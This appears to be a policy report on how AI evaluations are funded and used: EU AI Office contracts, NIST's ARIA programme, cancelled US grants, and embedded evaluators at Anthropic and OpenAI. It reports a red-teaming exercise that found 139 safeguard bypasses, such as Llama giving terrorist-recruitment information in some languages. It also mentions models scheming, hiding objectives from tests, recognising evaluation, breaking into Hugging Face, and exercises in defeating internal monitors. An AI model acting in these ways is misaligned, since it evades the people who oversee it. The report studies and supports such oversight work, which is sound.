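The winners are a mix of specialists and consultancies. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) describes three years of work by FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, with two partners and three subcontractors. SecureBio, which also has a contract with the US institute, will contribute existing biology tests and write new ones (SecureBio, 2026). Lot 5 went to Technopolis Group, a policy consultancy that had helped the AI Office prepare its code of practice. Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) lists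 the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford among the group's partners, and gives the end of 2028 as the project's end date.

Under the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act* tender, contractors on the first five lots hold workshops with the AI Office to work out how a model could cause harm and at what point the risk becomes serious. They then choose or build tests for those scenarios. They also write a standard procedure for reporting results, brief officials on new developments, and carry out more complex studies on request, such as uplift studies, which measure how much better people perform a dangerous task with a model's help.

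The new tests will be private to the Commission, so other researchers cannot reuse or check them, just as they cannot rerun CAISI's PortBench. The contractors will also add existing public evaluations to the AI Office's system. The office could therefore use a good benchmark that a university group published in 2024, even if the group did not win a contract.

The amounts are small for the work involved. If the six organisations on Lot 1 shared its €1.8 million equally over three years, each would receive €100,000 a year, roughly enough for one specialist. The whole tender is about half the size of Britain's £15 million fund for alignment research. But it has a user who can act on the results, and it pays for research on bias, which the American and British institutes have dropped.

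### Did competitiveness replace safety?

Many critics of the Omnibus believe that the EU has shifted its priorities from safety to competitiveness. Some of the best evidence comes from February 2025, when the Commission adopted the programme that listed the liability directive for withdrawal. On the same day, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI investment, including €20 billion for very large computing centres.

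The Commission later awarded cloud computing contracts worth up to €180 million over six years, according to Help Net Security's *EU pushes for stronger cloud sovereignty, awards €180 million to four providers*. That is at most €30 million a year, about ten times the annual value of the AI Office's tender. In 2026 the Commission also ran a competition to build a large European model. Digital Watch's *EU selects EUROPA consortium to build multilingual frontier AI model* reports that the winner will build an open-source model covering all 24 official EU languages.

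The ratios between these figures, which range from ten to thousands, are a poor measure of how much more the EU values infrastructure than safety. Computing centres need buildings, chips and electricity, while a team can write an excellent test of a model's skill with pathogens for less than the price of a few racks of chips. The largest totals also include money that the Commission hopes private investors will provide, including €150 billion of the €200 billion. A government can have a strict safety policy and a small research budget if it makes companies pay for testing, and the tender leaves out everything developers spend to comply with the Act, as well as the AI Office's own staff.

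Infrastructure spending can even add to the demand for tests. The European model must have more than 400 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. A common estimate of the operations needed for training is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. With 400 billion parameters, training would pass the Act's threshold of 10^25 operations at about 4.2 trillion tokens, which is less than many recent large models have used. A design that activates only some of its parameters for each token would need more data to reach the threshold. The winning consortium may well have to evaluate its model for systemic risk, like its American competitors.

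The legislative texts are better evidence than the budgets of whether priorities changed, but that evidence is mixed. The preamble to the Omnibus gives competitiveness and innovation as reasons for simplifying the rules on products, and legislators also softened a duty to train staff in the use of AI. But supporting innovation was already an aim of the original Act, and the Omnibus also added two bans and gave the AI Office more powers. The Commission signed its evaluation contracts about a year after the supposed change.

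Concerns about competitiveness gained influence over the rules for ordinary AI products, where companies complained about the cost of compliance, but there is little sign so far that they have weakened the rules for frontier models. As in the United States and Britain, researchers who test models for weapons or hacking skills still had a government user for their work, while much of the demand for fairness tests was postponed or never arrived. Europe at least kept the fairness duties in its law and funded some research on them.

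The AI Office's future budgets would be better evidence for or against this reading than a comparison with cloud contracts. In the Omnibus, legislators called for "adequate" money and enough permanent expert staff to enforce the Act, but they set no amount and left the decision to the normal budget process. The evaluation contracts expire around the end of 2028, when the Commission will have to decide whether to pay for the same kind of work again.

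## Research left without a user

The contractors who build tests for the EU's AI Office know who will use them until the end of 2028. American researchers had less certainty in 2025. Some finished studies that the sponsoring agency then shelved, and others lost grants halfway through. Much of this research survived in some form, and some of the losses had causes other than politics.

### What counts as stranded research

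Research is stranded when its intended user is gone and no one else has taken it up. A user is anyone who acts on its results or runs its tests, such as an official who sets a threshold or a developer who fixes a model. A test of an AI model's hacking skill isn't stranded if a ministry stops using it but an insurer starts.

Unpublished work may still have a user, because the sponsor can act on it privately. CAISI, for example, could keep testing models after officials told it to pause its public reports in 2026. When a team loses its grant, people may still want the results, but the team can no longer afford to produce them. Work can also continue under another name, and anyone who searches only for the old name will wrongly count it as lost.

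Technical change can make a test useless under any government. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that testers can measure a model's bias or robustness from its outputs, but cannot prove from them that it has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective during the test produces the same outputs as a model without one. An output test built to rule out hidden objectives would therefore be flawed whoever won the election. A good bias test does not have this flaw, so if its developers lose their user, the reason is probably not technical.

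### The red-teaming exercise of October 2024

The best-known case came from NIST's Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme, which studies what happens when people use AI systems in realistic settings. When NIST launched ARIA in May 2024, it intended the results to support testing at the US AI Safety Institute. According to NIST (2024), ARIA also partly fulfilled an instruction in the 2023 executive order to create benchmarks for evaluating AI. Within 13 months, the government had revoked the order and dropped the institute's original tasks.

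Humane Intelligence, a non-profit that organises public tests of AI, ran an online round for ARIA in September and October 2024. Any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol, and 457 people did. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You*, a paper by organisers and participants, reports that the organisers then chose red-teamers from the 30 highest scorers for an in-person exercise. It took place that October in Arlington, Virginia, at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning in information security. About 40 people took part over two days, so some were probably selected another way.

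Companies applied to have their products tested, and the organisers accepted four. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, a summary of a WIRED investigation, lists the targets as Meta's language model Llama, the AI modelling platform Anote, Synthesia's video avatar generator, and a security system from Robust Intelligence, now part of Cisco. Two teams attacked the products through an interface built for the purpose. They tried to make them produce harmful outputs in six risk categories from NIST AI 600-1, the agency's guidance on generative AI. They also had to judge whether those categories were useful for testing.

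The teams found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. Llama gave information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Gujarati, Marathi or Telugu. Other systems disclosed personal data or gave advice on cyberattacks. The total is hard to interpret because the public accounts don't give the number of attempts or rank the attacks by severity, and it doesn't show which product was safest.

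The red-teamers also found some of NIST's categories too vague to use. If a guideline describes a harm loosely, one tester will record a failure where another sees none, and their counts can't be compared. This may have been the most valuable result, because a badly defined category affects every test that relies on it, while an attack on Llama may stop working when Meta releases a new version.

### Why the report stayed unpublished

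The participants wrote a report that NIST never released. One of them confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), which notes that it was January 2025 and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions. Several people familiar with the matter told WIRED that NIST withheld the report to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. None is reported to have described an order from Trump's team, so officials may have been guessing what their new superiors would dislike.

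The change of administration did not stop all of ARIA's publications. NIST's *ARIA Design Document* is dated December 20, 2024, more than six weeks after the election. But it describes methods, which were much less likely to upset anyone than a list of working attacks on companies' products.

A former NIST employee told WIRED that publishing such studies had been very difficult even under Biden. If so, the report might have gone unpublished after a Democratic victory too. One anonymous participant instead suspected that the reason was hostility to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The theory that the government had become more interested in AI-enabled weapons of mass destruction is weak, because help with cyberattacks and terrorist recruitment is also a national security matter, and NIST later published tests of meal planners.

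Caution during the transition could explain the decision to hold the report back in January, but not the failure to release it since, because NIST published ARIA's main pilot report in November 2025 and still kept this one back. The Action Plan's recommendation to cut misinformation and DEI from NIST's risk framework is a better explanation for the later period. A report on how well NIST's categories worked would have drawn attention to guidance that officials now wanted to rewrite. They probably didn't object to red-teaming itself, since the same plan called for more of it.

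This is informed guesswork. WIRED relied largely on unnamed people, and both NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment.

The report only partly fits the definition of stranded research. Company representatives attended the exercise, so the four developers could have fixed the problems they saw, and NIST could have used the criticism of its categories. Other developers and researchers had none of the findings until WIRED described some of them in August 2025. People who had downloaded Llama had particular reason to want the details, because Meta cannot repair copies that already run on other people's computers.

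The organisers published a paper in October 2025 that describes the exercise but does not list the attacks. They call the sponsor of the CAMLIS event "an undisclosed U.S. government partner", although they thank colleagues at NIST. Most of the 139 attacks are probably obsolete, so releasing the report today would be useful mainly for its findings about the categories.

The method kept some users. In late 2024 Humane Intelligence ran a similar exercise with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, testing models for bias across nine countries and languages. Singapore's government has been following up on the results, which also supplied data for new benchmarks.

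### What ARIA published

ARIA continued under its own name. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports on the pilot, for which five organisations submitted seven AI applications. NIST tested the applications at three levels: with fixed prompts, with red-teamers, and with ordinary users in a field test.

The three tasks were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks. One application had to discuss television series without giving away the plot, which stood in for protecting private or dangerous information (NIST, 2025). A meal planner had to follow a user's diet, which represented problems of personalisation such as harmful bias. A travel assistant had to avoid inventing places and routes, which represented the risk of confident false statements. An application failed if it released forbidden content or withheld something the user was allowed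 to know.

Even these simple rules were hard to apply. Before NIST calibrated the judgements, annotators judging whether an application had broken a rule answered "unable to determine" 111 times out of 741. The red-teamers at CAMLIS had complained of a similar problem with much more serious harms.

NIST combined the judgements of annotators and testers into a score from 0 to 10, on which a higher number means more risk. The scores it published as examples fit a simple rule. Each level of testing receives an average of its component scores, and the application receives the worst of the three averages:

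S = max(M, R, F)

where M is the score from fixed prompts, R from red-teaming and F from field testing. The meal planner scored 6.30 with fixed prompts, which included requests for a nut allergy and for a patient with coeliac disease. It scored 3.39 with red-teamers and 2.80 with ordinary users, so its overall score was 6.30. A plain average of the three would have been 4.16 and would have partly hidden the failure that the fixed prompts exposed.

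The example scores measure only validity and reliability, roughly whether the application did what it should. A meal planner could score well and still give worse answers to users of one ethnic group, because no part of the score compares groups. ARIA's survival is therefore good news for research on evaluation methods, but it doesn't show that NIST still tests for discrimination.

In September 2026 NIST published a planning manual that sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. The manual could help ARIA gain users outside NIST, but its publication is not evidence that anyone has used it.

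### Why the programme outlived the report

The executive order gave NIST a reason to start ARIA, but the program could continue without it because the agency's Information Technology Laboratory had run similar evaluations of technology for decades. ARIA also did not threaten developers, who chose whether to submit an AI application and could stay anonymous. Its lead told AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals, that NIST had not designed it for oversight or certification.

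The stand-in tasks probably helped as well, because a report on television spoilers gives a politician much less to object to than one on disinformation, even if both use the same method. But NIST had chosen the tasks before the election, so it did not invent them to please Trump's officials. Misinformation wasn't completely taboo either, since Mark Przybocki, a division chief at NIST, still named it as one of the impacts behind the pilot, in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*.

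Timing and staff mattered too. By November 2025 the Action Plan had called for investment in the science of measuring AI, so NIST could present the pilot as part of the president's policy. Enough people had also stayed to finish the work. All eight people who wrote the pilot report had worked on the December 2024 design document, and five of them later helped write the manual.

Some of their colleagues took the approach outside the US government. By May 2025 Reva Schwartz, who had led ARIA, had left NIST and was working at a company called Civitaas Insights. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues for a new system of evaluation focused on AI's effects in the real world. Schwartz's co-authors include Rumman Chowdhury of Humane Intelligence and five researchers from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, a measurement institute.

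### The rewritten partner agreement

In March 2025 NIST also changed what it asked of outside partners. The companies, universities and other organisations in the AI Safety Institute's consortium sign a Cooperative Research and Development Agreement (CRADA) with NIST. WIRED reported that NIST had rewritten the agreement, dropping "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members and asking them instead to prioritise reducing "ideological bias". NIST also removed a request for tools that authenticate content and trace where it came from.

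The new wording made the government's preferences clear, but its direct effect was limited. Under a CRADA, a federal laboratory can share staff, equipment and data with a partner but can't pay it. A university group that tested models for racial bias therefore didn't lose a salary, but it did lose an invitation to contribute and perhaps a route to influence federal guidance.

To show that the new wording left any research without a user, someone would have to name a project that stopped. That is difficult because NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. A project on fairness may have ended in March 2025, or the consortium may never have done much work on fairness.

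In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups. One develops tools for ARIA. Another works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, on Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), a programme that studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning in language models. *IARPA BENGAL Lightning Talk* (Emrey, 2023) shows that the programme already existed in October 2023, so its name is not evidence that fairness research had returned under a safer title. It aims to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, rather than to protect job applicants or voters.

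NIST also announced that it was "restarting" the consortium's task group on chemical and biological security. That group had lapsed even though its subject was among the administration's highest priorities for AI testing, so hostility to the topic can't explain the lapse. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, from July 2026, say that much of the consortium's earlier work will continue and that its activities should "resume in earnest" in August. The whole consortium therefore seems to have been largely inactive, and members working on fairness may have lost time for the same reason as those working on pathogens.

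Outsiders may find it even harder to follow the consortium from now on. Under the amended agreement, members may use only a fixed statement to describe their participation in public. They must also send NIST drafts of any opinion pieces they plan to publish.

### Cancelled grants and partial restorations

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic research, says in *Updates on priorities* (2025) that it will not support research aimed at combating misinformation if others could use it to infringe Americans' freedom of speech. The agency lists misinformation and DEI among the subjects of the grants it terminated.

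*National Science Foundation Terminates Hundreds of Active Research Awards* (Miller and Zimmer, 2025) reported that NSF had cancelled more than 400 grants by late April 2025. By September, NSF had cancelled more than 1,600, together worth more than $1 billion. These totals are a poor measure of cuts to AI research, since most of the early cancellations came from divisions that fund research on education and equity.

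At least two of the projects that lost federal money that spring concerned AI. Casey Fiesler of the University of Colorado Boulder was studying how to teach people about AI when NSF ended the grant more than a year early. NSF gave no individual explanation, and Fiesler suspected that the word "misinformation" in the project's summary was to blame. Researchers at the Rochester Institute of Technology lost a grant to design a tool for detecting AI-generated videos and photos, according to *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation* (Myers, 2025).

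Fiesler's suspicion is plausible. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer at the same university, lost a grant for research on evading censorship in China, and thought officials might have reacted to the word "censorship" alone. NSF denies having a list of words to avoid.

Both AI projects lost their funding, but schools could still use research on teaching AI, and newspapers could still use a good detector, though not an unfinished one. NSF also waived the report in which grant holders normally summarise their results for the public, so partial findings may disappear unless the researchers write them up unpaid.

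In June 2025 a federal judge in California ordered NSF to reinstate grants to University of California researchers, and NSF restored 114, about 7% of the 1,600. It kept the original end dates, so researchers who had lost two months of work had to apply for an extension. Lakhani (2025), in *Judge allows Trump to cut more than $1bn*, reported that another judge declined to stop the cancellations in a separate case brought by organisations representing scientists across the country.

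In May 2026, the Ninth Circuit narrowed the California order in *Thakur v. Trump*. It upheld the order for researchers who had lost grants because of Trump's orders against DEI, since ending a grant to suppress a viewpoint probably violates the First Amendment. It reversed the order for researchers who complained only that they had received a form letter with no individual explanation. That complaint is essentially a contract dispute, which the lower court probably had no power to decide.

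The ruling would probably do little to help someone who lost a misinformation research grant. That person might argue that NSF was suppressing a viewpoint too, but the judges ruled only on the orders against DEI, and their ruling covered only the University of California. None of the six researchers who brought the case worked on AI.

Universities could also negotiate. Northwestern University made a deal with the administration to restore its federal research funding, but The Daily Northwestern's *Stuck in limbo* (2025) reported in December that the terminated NSF grants had not been restored.

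### Which losses politics explains

The table applies the definitions to each case.

| Work | What happened to it | Evidence of a political cause |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming report of October 2024 | Finished but unpublished; attacks now probably obsolete | Fairly good, but from unnamed people |
| ARIA | Continued under its own name | No comparable loss |
| Consortium work on fairness and provenance | Unknown, because no public record names a project | Clear for the agreement's wording, absent for any project |
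| Consortium group on chemical and biological security | Lapsed, then restarted | None; the government favoured the subject |
| AI literacy project in Colorado | Lost its grant | Good, though NSF gave no individual reason |
| Detector for AI-generated images in Rochester | Lost its grant | Good |
| Tests for bias in AI models | Lost the US and British institutes as likely users, but kept one in the EU | Good |
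| Research on countering online misinformation | Lost funding and most of its main users | Good for agencies, weaker for companies |

Research on countering online misinformation comes closest to having no user. Myers reports that the FBI closed its unit on foreign influence operations and that the government's cybersecurity agency faced a cut of $491 million to programmes that had dealt with election misinformation or foreign propaganda. Facebook and Twitter, which once supported such research, had also cut back on moderating what their users see. A team that had found a way to slow the spread of AI-generated rumours before an election would have struggled in 2025 to find a federal agency or large American platform willing to try it.

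The administration openly gave political reasons for the federal cuts. The companies' retreat is harder to attribute, because it began before Trump returned to office. Republican investigations and lawsuits had put pressure on the field for years, but moderation also costs money, and Twitter's new owner disliked it. Some of this research would probably have lost its users whoever won the 2024 election.

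Fairness research is in a better position. Its tests still work, the EU's AI Office is paying for some new ones, and the law behind the rest of the European demand remains in place despite the postponement. An American group that tests hiring software may have to look for a user abroad, which is expensive and slow, but its work hasn't become useless. The institute stopped asking for work on content provenance and one related grant ended, but that is too little evidence to judge the whole field.

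NSF returns new proposals without a funding decision if they do not fit its priorities, sometimes after reviewers have written their assessments. Those projects do not appear in this table or in any list of terminated grants, and neither do projects that researchers decided not to propose.

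## Other sources of demand for evaluations

Evaluators who lost a government user in 2025 could turn to AI developers and donors. METR, the non-profit that had commented on the 2024 reporting rule, now works much more for developers. METR's list of announcements, *Updates*, includes three responses to federal consultations in 2024 and no assessments of a named developer. For 2026, up to early November, it includes eight such assessments, six of Anthropic and two of OpenAI, and no consultation responses. The list omits some of METR's work, and one organisation can't represent a whole field. But the change is large, and it began before the White House asked developers to hire auditors in the autumn of 2026.

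### Why developers let evaluators in

Since GPT-4, OpenAI has given outsiders early versions of its models to test. For GPT-5, it asked them to test hacking, laboratory planning, long tasks without human help, and attempts by the model to deceive people or escape oversight. These tests supplemented the ones OpenAI ran under its own safety framework. Developers' frameworks create some demand for outside tests, but developers write these frameworks themselves and can change them.

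Early in 2026, METR assessed whole companies as well as single models. Companies participating in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how their staff used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then approved what METR could disclose in the public version.

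Apollo Research tests whether models scheme, or covertly work against their developers. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model comes too late, because the company may have used the model internally for months by then, and the danger depends partly on how well the company monitors it. The paper's main example is the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models, which happened much earlier in development than a final test would have. The paper also lists evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, as a limitation. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but the Hugging Face example is a good one.

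In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI on September 12.

### METR at Anthropic

METR was already working inside Anthropic when Amodei made that commitment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, the units developers use to bill for model use. By mid-October, six METR employees had company equipment, workspace and access to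 internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It measured progress with Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Alternative analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

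The benchmark scores alone can't support that conclusion, because a ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration and 2.9 would mean nearly a tripling. Readers can't check much of the other evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could speed up other developers.

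Under the agreement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether a finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, stresses that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions. However, redactions could still prevent METR from publishing the evidence for them.

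A British parliamentary committee ran into this problem within weeks. Its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions on November 27. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that Anthropic could not provide the unredacted report. White accepted that this made METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing. The EU's AI Office, by contrast, can demand information from a developer and fine it for refusing. If evaluation work moves from regulators to developers, public bodies may therefore know less, even if the evaluators see more.

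METR has nevertheless published findings critical of Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk from automated research was low and judged that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. One problem was a survey on model use that had a small sample and overly coarse questions. Anthropic gave METR deeper access three months later. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in July were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

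These reviews answer only part of the criticism in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), which argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. The critical reviews are good evidence that the ties have not silenced METR, but they don't give it any power to make Anthropic act on a finding or continue the arrangement.

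Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The employee-like access Anthropic announced in October is for METR's team.

### OpenAI's agreements with four evaluators

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is an interpretability company. The table compares the tasks and publication terms in these agreements with those for METR at Anthropic.

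| Evaluator and developer | Subject | Main limits on publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | How much AI speeds up research | Anthropic may redact non-public information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | OpenAI may request redactions; claims from staff interviews need its confirmation or independent proof |
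| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run that uses reinforcement learning (learning from rewards) | OpenAI may redact confidential information and request delays |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI may request redactions; no results on models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs by examining a model's internals | Written mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some findings will be public |

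Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the most detailed assessment, with six people working within OpenAI for four months. They will assess four claims: that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The first stage gives Apollo access to model versions saved during training and to records of suspicious behaviour. Testing only the released model could address the second claim but would provide very little evidence about the other three.

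OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot, starting in early December, in which Transluce has access to only a few models and selected internal tests. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it requested and what OpenAI declined.

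The ban on publishing results about internal models is the most damaging restriction, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce can send the full findings to the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside OpenAI's management will see them. The public won't learn about a fault in an internal model unless the same fault appears in a released one.

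Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the agreements fall short of Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce agrees that its access in its own pilot is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce and OpenAI plan a more complete assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. OpenAI could therefore end much of this demand by not renewing its short agreements.

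### Can developers shape the questions?

A company that pays its evaluators can choose a lenient one, limit the questions, or decline to hire the same group again. Because of this risk, Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits. They also propose compulsory disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods before people move between a developer and its auditor. An oversight body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, much as the US regulator of financial auditors polices accounting firms. Several of the people making these proposals work at METR, Apollo or Transluce, which would gain from more auditing but would also have to follow the rules.

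METR and Transluce have partly avoided the problem by refusing payment. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. But it uses many free tokens for its research and engineering, and would lose a lot if developers stopped supplying them.

Control over access gives a developer much the same influence as control over a fee. OpenAI and METR chose the largest reinforcement learning run for METR's first assessment. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but the assessment would not cover a serious problem in a smaller one. Transluce is to assess the tests OpenAI already uses. It can also bring some of its own, which helps because a review limited to existing tests could easily miss a risk that nobody at OpenAI had thought to test for.

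The agreements include some safeguards. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee. OpenAI's protocols also cover conflicts of interest and "cool off periods". The right to disclose restrictions may be the most useful safeguard because it lets readers discount a conclusion if they learn, for example, that OpenAI refused to release half the relevant records. This right is less useful when the redacted evidence is hard to describe without revealing secrets, as METR found at Anthropic.

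None of these safeguards guarantees that a developer will act on a finding. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded assessments may achieve little if they have little influence on developers' decisions. The public terms of the OpenAI pilots do not appear to let an evaluator delay a release or stop a training run.

### What donors pay for

Donors pay for much of the work that developers use. METR's first large institutional grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative based at TED, in October 2024, before the presidential election. A year later, METR (2025) told potential donors that each of its main areas of work could use about $5 million in 2026. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. That is about seven times the US institute's annual allocation, though the commitments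 may cover several years.

Epoch AI has grown in a similar way. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million in October 2026 from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Epoch also studies data centres and the economics of AI, so only part of this money supports evaluations.

Epoch's index illustrates the difference between paying for research and using it. Donors support Epoch, Anthropic adapted the index for its own models, and METR used Anthropic's version to estimate how fast research was accelerating. If Anthropic had ignored the index, Epoch's donors could still have paid for it, but METR would have needed another measure. Without the donors, the index might have gone without updates while Anthropic kept using it.

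Donors usually have no confidential models to protect, so they have less reason than developers to limit what researchers publish. But they can't give researchers access to unreleased models, and they have no say in whether a model is released.

Some philanthropically funded evaluators also have government support. METR's supporters include the UK AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the EU's AI Office. Relying on one donor is also risky. If Coefficient Giving changed its priorities, Epoch could lose a large source of income as suddenly as researchers lost their NSF grants, and it would have no right to appeal to a court.

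Longterm Wiki's *Humanity AI* describes a coalition of foundations that announced a pledge of $500 million over five years in October 2025. The coalition could spend some of it on tests for social harms, but the pledge is for AI work in general, so the total doesn't indicate how much will go to those tests.

Insurers and business customers might also buy evaluations. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide which AI risks insurers may exclude, and to require frontier developers that sell to the state to carry insurance. Tsoy's model predicts that competing customers of a model provider will spend more on safety than would maximise their industry's profits. Neither argument shows that anyone has bought an evaluation, and a research group would be unwise to hire staff based on either.

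### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The White House Accord, which Trump and the companies signed on September 29, 2026, combines voluntary demand for evaluations with political pressure. Anthropic describes it as a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". On December 3, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

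The Accord counts as regulatory demand even though no law requires the work. Like the testing agreements of August 2024, it depends on the companies' consent. Unlike in those agreements, the testers are private, so the demand could reach independent evaluators directly. The Accord also comes a year before the first compulsory audits in Illinois.

The companies are due to have hired their auditors a month before the minimum standards are issued. An auditor hired in December may have to agree on the scope of an audit without knowing which controls the standards will require. SB 1047 could have produced a similar gap. It is also unclear how independent the auditors must be, whether they must test models or only check records, who will receive their reports, and what happens to a company that misses the deadline.

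The meaning of "auditor" matters most to evaluators. OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way to meet its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz finds that plausible, but worries that the Accord has let the company retreat from Altman's stronger promise. If so, a government-arranged pledge could lower the standard a company had set for itself. If short pilots count, a company can also meet the deadline before its evaluators have found anything. Transluce's six-week pilot, for example, will not end until January.

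The deadline may not bring evaluators much income either. METR and Transluce are not charging for their assessments, though commercial auditors such as Accenture presumably will. A company that accepts a free outside assessment might claim to have done what the White House asked. Donors would then be paying for a service that the government arranged and trillion-dollar companies received.

Much of this demand would probably exist without the Accord. Amodei and Altman made their promises more than two weeks before the signing, and METR had been working inside Anthropic since August. The Accord may still make those promises harder to abandon. Its effect should be easier to see at the other four companies, but METR had already worked with Google DeepMind and Meta on pilot risk assessments, so a new contract in December would not prove that the White House had created a new client.

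The Accord is also easy to end. A company can leave it, and a president can lose interest or use the threat of stricter rules to renegotiate it. It could outlast a change of president, as the agreements of August 2024 did, but a research group would be taking a risk by training auditors for ten years of work because of a promise barely two months old. Contracts signed in December would at least run for their agreed terms whatever happened to the Accord.

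### Where demand grew and where it did not

Total demand for evaluation has probably grown since 2024. The US institute kept testing models, the EU signed its first large evaluation contracts, developers opened their offices to outside testers, and METR raised far more than it had asked for a year earlier. Nobody publishes a total across governments, developers and donors, so this judgement rests on a few visible organisations. These may be unusually successful, since a small group that closed in 2025 would be much harder to notice.

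Part of the demand for evaluations moved from officials to developers, but the reversals were probably not the main cause. Models became more capable, and the hacking incidents of summer 2026 gave Anthropic and OpenAI urgent reasons to understand how their models behaved during training. The companies would likely have wanted help with that even if Biden's order had stayed in force.

Research on AI agents and loss of control gained the most. METR, Apollo and Transluce all study whether models misbehave in ways their developers have missed, and METR has also tested the systems meant to catch such misbehaviour. In March a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October an employee of METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. Researchers in this field can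 now also find users for their work in the EU's AI Office and get funding from Britain's alignment fund.

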